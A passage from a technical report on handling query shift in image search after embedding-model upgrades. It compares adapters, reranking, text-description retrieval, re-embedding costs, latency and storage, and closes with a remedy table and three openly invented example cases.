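| Old model for both | 21.8% | 21.8% | 28.0% |
| Drift-Adapter, which imitates old queries | 21.7% | 24.2% | 26.8% |
| XBT, which also fine-tunes the new encoder | 22.4% | 23.2% | 22.7% |
| Blend of old and new queries | 23.3% | 25.8% | 29.7% |
| VIBRA | 25.9% | 30.3% | 30.0% |
| New model for both, after re-embedding | 28.2% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

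VIBRA scores 2.3 points lower than re-embedding in the first upgrade and more than 21 points lower in the other two, achieving 64%, 29% and 9% of the possible gain. Most of the gain from upgrading to SigLIP 2 requires new image vectors, because an old index limits every query-side method. If the old encoder gave two photographs the same vector, they get the same score for every query. Mapping the stored vectors into the new model's space instead has the same limit.

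Reports on such adapters often give recall as a share of the new model's recall, which can hide a loss. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, tested five families of adapters on text and code search. In one upgrade, the new model raised R@10 from 83.4% to 88.1%, so an adapter had to keep 94.7% of the new model's recall just to match the old model. The best adapter kept 64%. Across 15 upgrades, adapters beat the old model in only one, by at most 0.4 points. In the first SigLIP 2 upgrade in the table, an adapter needs to keep only 42% to match the old model, because the new model is so much better. An adapter therefore has the best chance of helping when the new model is much better than the old one, but that is also when it falls furthest short of the new model's recall.

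Adapters could also let a generalist embedding model search a CLIP index with composed queries. In *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility*, Byun (2026) trains one on 558,000 pairs of stored embeddings in one to two hours on eight A100 GPUs. The adapter learns to imitate the old model's vectors and to preserve the distances and angles between the new model's vectors. It doesn't need the new model's weights, so it also suits models available only through an API.

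Operators who do re-embed can improve results before they finish. Zhao and colleagues let the old index propose 50 candidates per query, encode those with the new model on the spot, and rank them by the new scores. In the upgrade described above, recall came within 0.2 points of the new model's after the system had re-encoded 26% of the collection. If $N$ is the size of the collection and $K$ the number of candidates, the expected share encoded after $m$ random queries is at most

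$$1-\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^m$$

For 10 million images, 50 candidates and 100,000 queries, that is 39%. This method only postpones the encoding, because the operator must encode everything before retiring the old index. *RELAY* (2026) describes a related approach that trains the query encoder first, so that results improve before re-embedding starts. During the changeover, scores from old and new vectors may not be on the same scale. Calibrating them separately improved results in 33 of the 39 combinations of method and upgrade that the paper tested.

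### Reranking the first results

In reranking, a stronger model reorders the first results from the existing index. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELIP*, use the same image encoder for both stages but show it the query the second time:

1. Search the index as usual and keep the first 100 images.
2. Use a small network to turn the query's text embedding into ten extra vectors.
3. Run the image encoder on each of the 100 images again, with the extra vectors added to its first layer.
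4. Sort the images by their new similarity to the query.

On COCO, R@1 rose from 40.2% to 45.6% with CLIP and from 56.9% to 62.9% with SigLIP 2. It barely changed with BLIP-2 (68.3% to 68.4%), whose reranker already processes text and image together. For CLIP and SigLIP 2, Zhan and colleagues trained only the small network, so the stored vectors stay valid.

No reranker can recover an image that is missing from the first list:

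$$\text{R@1 after reranking}\;\le\;\text{R@}k\text{ before reranking}$$

In Lu and colleagues' product searches, extending the list from 50 results to 100 would double the work but raise this limit only from 72.0% to 78.6%.

The limit on reranking is much lower under severe query shift. With the smallest CLIP model in GRAPE's tests, the original XM3600 captions had an R@10 of 25.5%, so reranking ten results could not raise R@1 above that. Rewriting the captions in English with an untrained language model gave an R@1 almost twice that limit. An operator should therefore translate queries before reranking. ELIP is also weaker on languages that CLIP does not support, because its extra vectors come from CLIP's text embedding.

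### Searching written descriptions instead of images

Another way to handle long queries is to turn the images into text. *Vision-Free Retrieval* (Ntinou, Xenos and colleagues, 2025) introduces LexiCLIP, in which a vision-language model writes a detailed description of each image and a structured list of its objects. A text encoder with 0.3 billion parameters embeds both the descriptions and the queries, so LexiCLIP avoids CLIP's 77-token limit.

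| Model | Urban1k, R@1 for finding images | COCO, R@1 for finding images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (L/14) | 51.4% | 37.0% |
| OpenCLIP, 2.5 billion parameters | 81.9% | 51.3% |
| LexiCLIP, ordinary text encoder | 86.9% | 41.7% |
| LexiCLIP, encoder fine-tuned on descriptions | 97.1% | 52.7% |

The Urban1k score probably overstates the benefit for real users. Another vision-language model generated the Urban1k captions, so queries and descriptions are likely to mention similar details in similar ways. People wrote the COCO captions, and on COCO the fine-tuned version leads the large OpenCLIP model by only 1.4 points.

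Descriptions also lose information. In a check against COCO's object labels, they gave the exact class name for 69% of the labelled objects, though counting synonyms would raise that figure. Ntinou and colleagues expect the most omissions in crowded scenes and scenes with many small objects. If a description omits the black cat under the kitchen table, a query about the cat can't match that detail. A description may also mention objects that aren't there. The text encoder is English, so Swahili queries would still need translation. An operator can also keep the CLIP index and merge the results of both searches.

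### When rebuilding costs less than rewriting

Rebuilding has a single large cost, while rewriting adds a small cost to every query. If the gallery has $N$ images and the system rewrites $Q$ queries a day, the two costs are equal after

$$\frac{N\times\text{cost per image}}{Q\times\text{cost per rewrite}}\quad\text{days}$$

Time on one A100 can serve as the unit of cost. The calculation below rests on these assumptions:

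- The gallery has 10 million images, and the system rewrites 100,000 queries a day. Both figures are invented.
- A rewrite takes 0.41 seconds, Xu and Leiva's time for describing the target of a composed query with a 7-billion-parameter model. A smaller model that only handles text could be faster, and one that reasons first could be slower.
- Fast re-embedding takes 1.8 milliseconds per image. Yang and colleagues equate less than an hour of A100 training with re-encoding about two million images.
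- Slow re-embedding takes 7.4 milliseconds, the figure that Ntinou and colleagues give for the 2.5-billion-parameter OpenCLIP.
- Writing a description takes 0.2 seconds with their unoptimised code, and embedding it takes 1.6 milliseconds.
- Labour, storage, loading the images and building the search structure cost nothing.

| Index job | GPU time for 10 million images | Break-even | Break-even with 1 billion images |
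|---|---|---|---|
| Fast re-embedding | 5 hours | 0.4 days | 44 days |
| Slow re-embedding | 21 hours | 1.8 days | 180 days |
| Descriptions | 560 hours | 49 days | 13.5 years |

GPU time is a weak argument against re-embedding a gallery of this size, but it matters more when few queries need rewriting. If only 5% of the 100,000 queries are in a rare language, slow re-embedding takes 36 days to break even instead of 1.8. An operator who buys rewrites through an API can put prices into the same formula.

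The calculation also assumes that the new model can handle the queries without a rewriter. For example, an operator who rebuilt the index with SigLIP 2 for users who search in Telugu would probably still need to translate their queries.

Retraining a text encoder also requires preparing training data, which can take a lot of compute. Han and colleagues' training took only a few hours, but they first translated a million captions into ten languages. If a translation takes as much compute as a rewrite, those ten million translations are equivalent to 100 days of rewriting at 100,000 queries a day. Using an existing set of translations, such as the one Visheratin published in 201 languages, avoids most of this work.

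Reranking can take more compute than either. At 100,000 queries a day, running an image encoder on 100 results per query means encoding 10 million images a day, as many as are in the whole gallery.

### Delay, storage and other systems that use the vectors

Users notice delay more than GPU time. The measurements below come from different machines, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Extra step in a search | Added time |
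|---|---|
| VIBRA's adapter for text queries | 0.4–0.9 ms |
| Running the old text encoder as well as the new one | About 8 ms |
| Describing the target of a composed query | 410 ms |
| Translating a query into English | 459 ms |
| Reranking 50 images one at a time with a vision-language model | 6 seconds |

Chung and colleagues measured the average translation time on a TITAN Xp, an old graphics card. In the same test, Multilingual-CLIP took 94 milliseconds, including image encoding, which a search with an existing index does not need. A multilingual text encoder is therefore attractive when results must appear as the user types. For other searches, the operator can store rewrites of common queries and reuse them without running the language model again.

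Other systems, such as duplicate detection, recommendations or classifiers trained on the embeddings, may depend on the old image vectors. They need testing or retraining if the image encoder changes. Replacing only the text encoder doesn't affect them, but it can make stored caption vectors incompatible with new queries and make any fixed similarity cutoff for hiding images unsuitable.

During a changeover, the operator usually keeps both the old and new indexes. At four bytes per number, 10 million vectors take up 20 gigabytes with CLIP B/32 (512 numbers per vector) and 46 gigabytes with SigLIP 2 (1,152 numbers per vector). Every new image also needs a vector in each index until the operator retires the old index.

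### From symptom to first remedy

Any repair should follow the paired test described earlier, which compares a shifted query with a short English caption on the same index. The table lists the remedy to try first for each test result.

| Symptom | First remedy | Result that shows it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The query contains typing errors or stock phrases | Correct or delete them before encoding | Recall does not rise |
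| A human English translation succeeds, but the original fails | Machine translation into a short caption | Recall stays far below that of the human translation |
| A short caption succeeds, but a long passage fails | Rewriting with a word limit | Recall is no higher than with the original passage |
| A caption of the wanted image succeeds, but the composed query fails | A description of the target from one vision-language model | Recall is no higher than with the user's text alone |
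| The right image is in the first 100 results but rarely first | Reranking | R@1 barely rises, or the delay is too long |
| Rewriting works but is too slow | A text encoder trained to match the stored vectors | Recall is below that of rewriting, or English searches get worse |
| Several good English captions all fail | A new image encoder, tested on a sample | Recall on the sample is no higher than with the old encoder |

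A sample for testing a new image encoder should include the correct images for all the test queries and many other images. Even then, the result may not hold for a larger collection. Zhao and colleagues used a million text passages to set limits on the quality loss, but the limits did not hold for one of three upgrades when they searched 8.8 million passages. An operator should therefore repeat the comparison on a larger sample before rebuilding the full index.

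The numbers in the following three cases are invented.

A picture agency has 10 million photographs in a CLIP index, and 5,000 of its daily queries are in Swahili. On 400 test queries, R@10 is 15% with the Swahili text and 45% with human translations, so the existing index can return many of the right images. Machine translation reaches 40%, which recovers 83% of the loss. It helps 112 queries and harms 12, a gain of 25 points with a standard error of 2.5. The agency should keep machine translation, which takes about 34 minutes of GPU time a day. If it had reached only 22%, it would have failed as a remedy, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. The agency should then have tried a better translator or a multilingual text encoder that fits its index before considering new image vectors, because the human translations work with the existing ones.

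A town archive has 200,000 photographs, and historians search it with paragraphs from books. R@10 is 50% with the original paragraphs, 70% with captions that a person wrote from the paragraphs alone, and 48% with rewrites from a small language model. The rewriter has failed, even if its sentences read well. The archive should next try a stronger model, with a word limit and examples of good captions in the prompt. If recall stays at or below 50%, it can test adding written descriptions of the photographs. Describing all of them would take about 11 GPU hours, so a full trial is practical. But the descriptions will not remove irrelevant details, such as council votes and repair costs, from the queries, so the archive should test them with both the original paragraphs and the rewrites.

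A furniture shop lets customers upload a photograph of a chair and type "in green". R@10 is 20% with the text alone, 25% with the photograph alone and 30% with the sum of their vectors. Searching with a vision-language model's description of the wanted chair raises it to 45%, so the description is a good first remedy. It also puts the right chair in the first 100 results for 80% of queries, so reranking could improve the order further if customers accept the delay. If the description had reached only 21%, barely more than the text alone, the results would probably be green chairs of the wrong design, because the description had lost the details that identify the chair. The shop should then try multiplying the centred photograph and text scores, which keeps the photograph's vector in the search, before building an index for a generalist embedding model. In either case, it should count how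 many of the first ten results show the original chair in its old colour, since recall does not penalise those mistakes.
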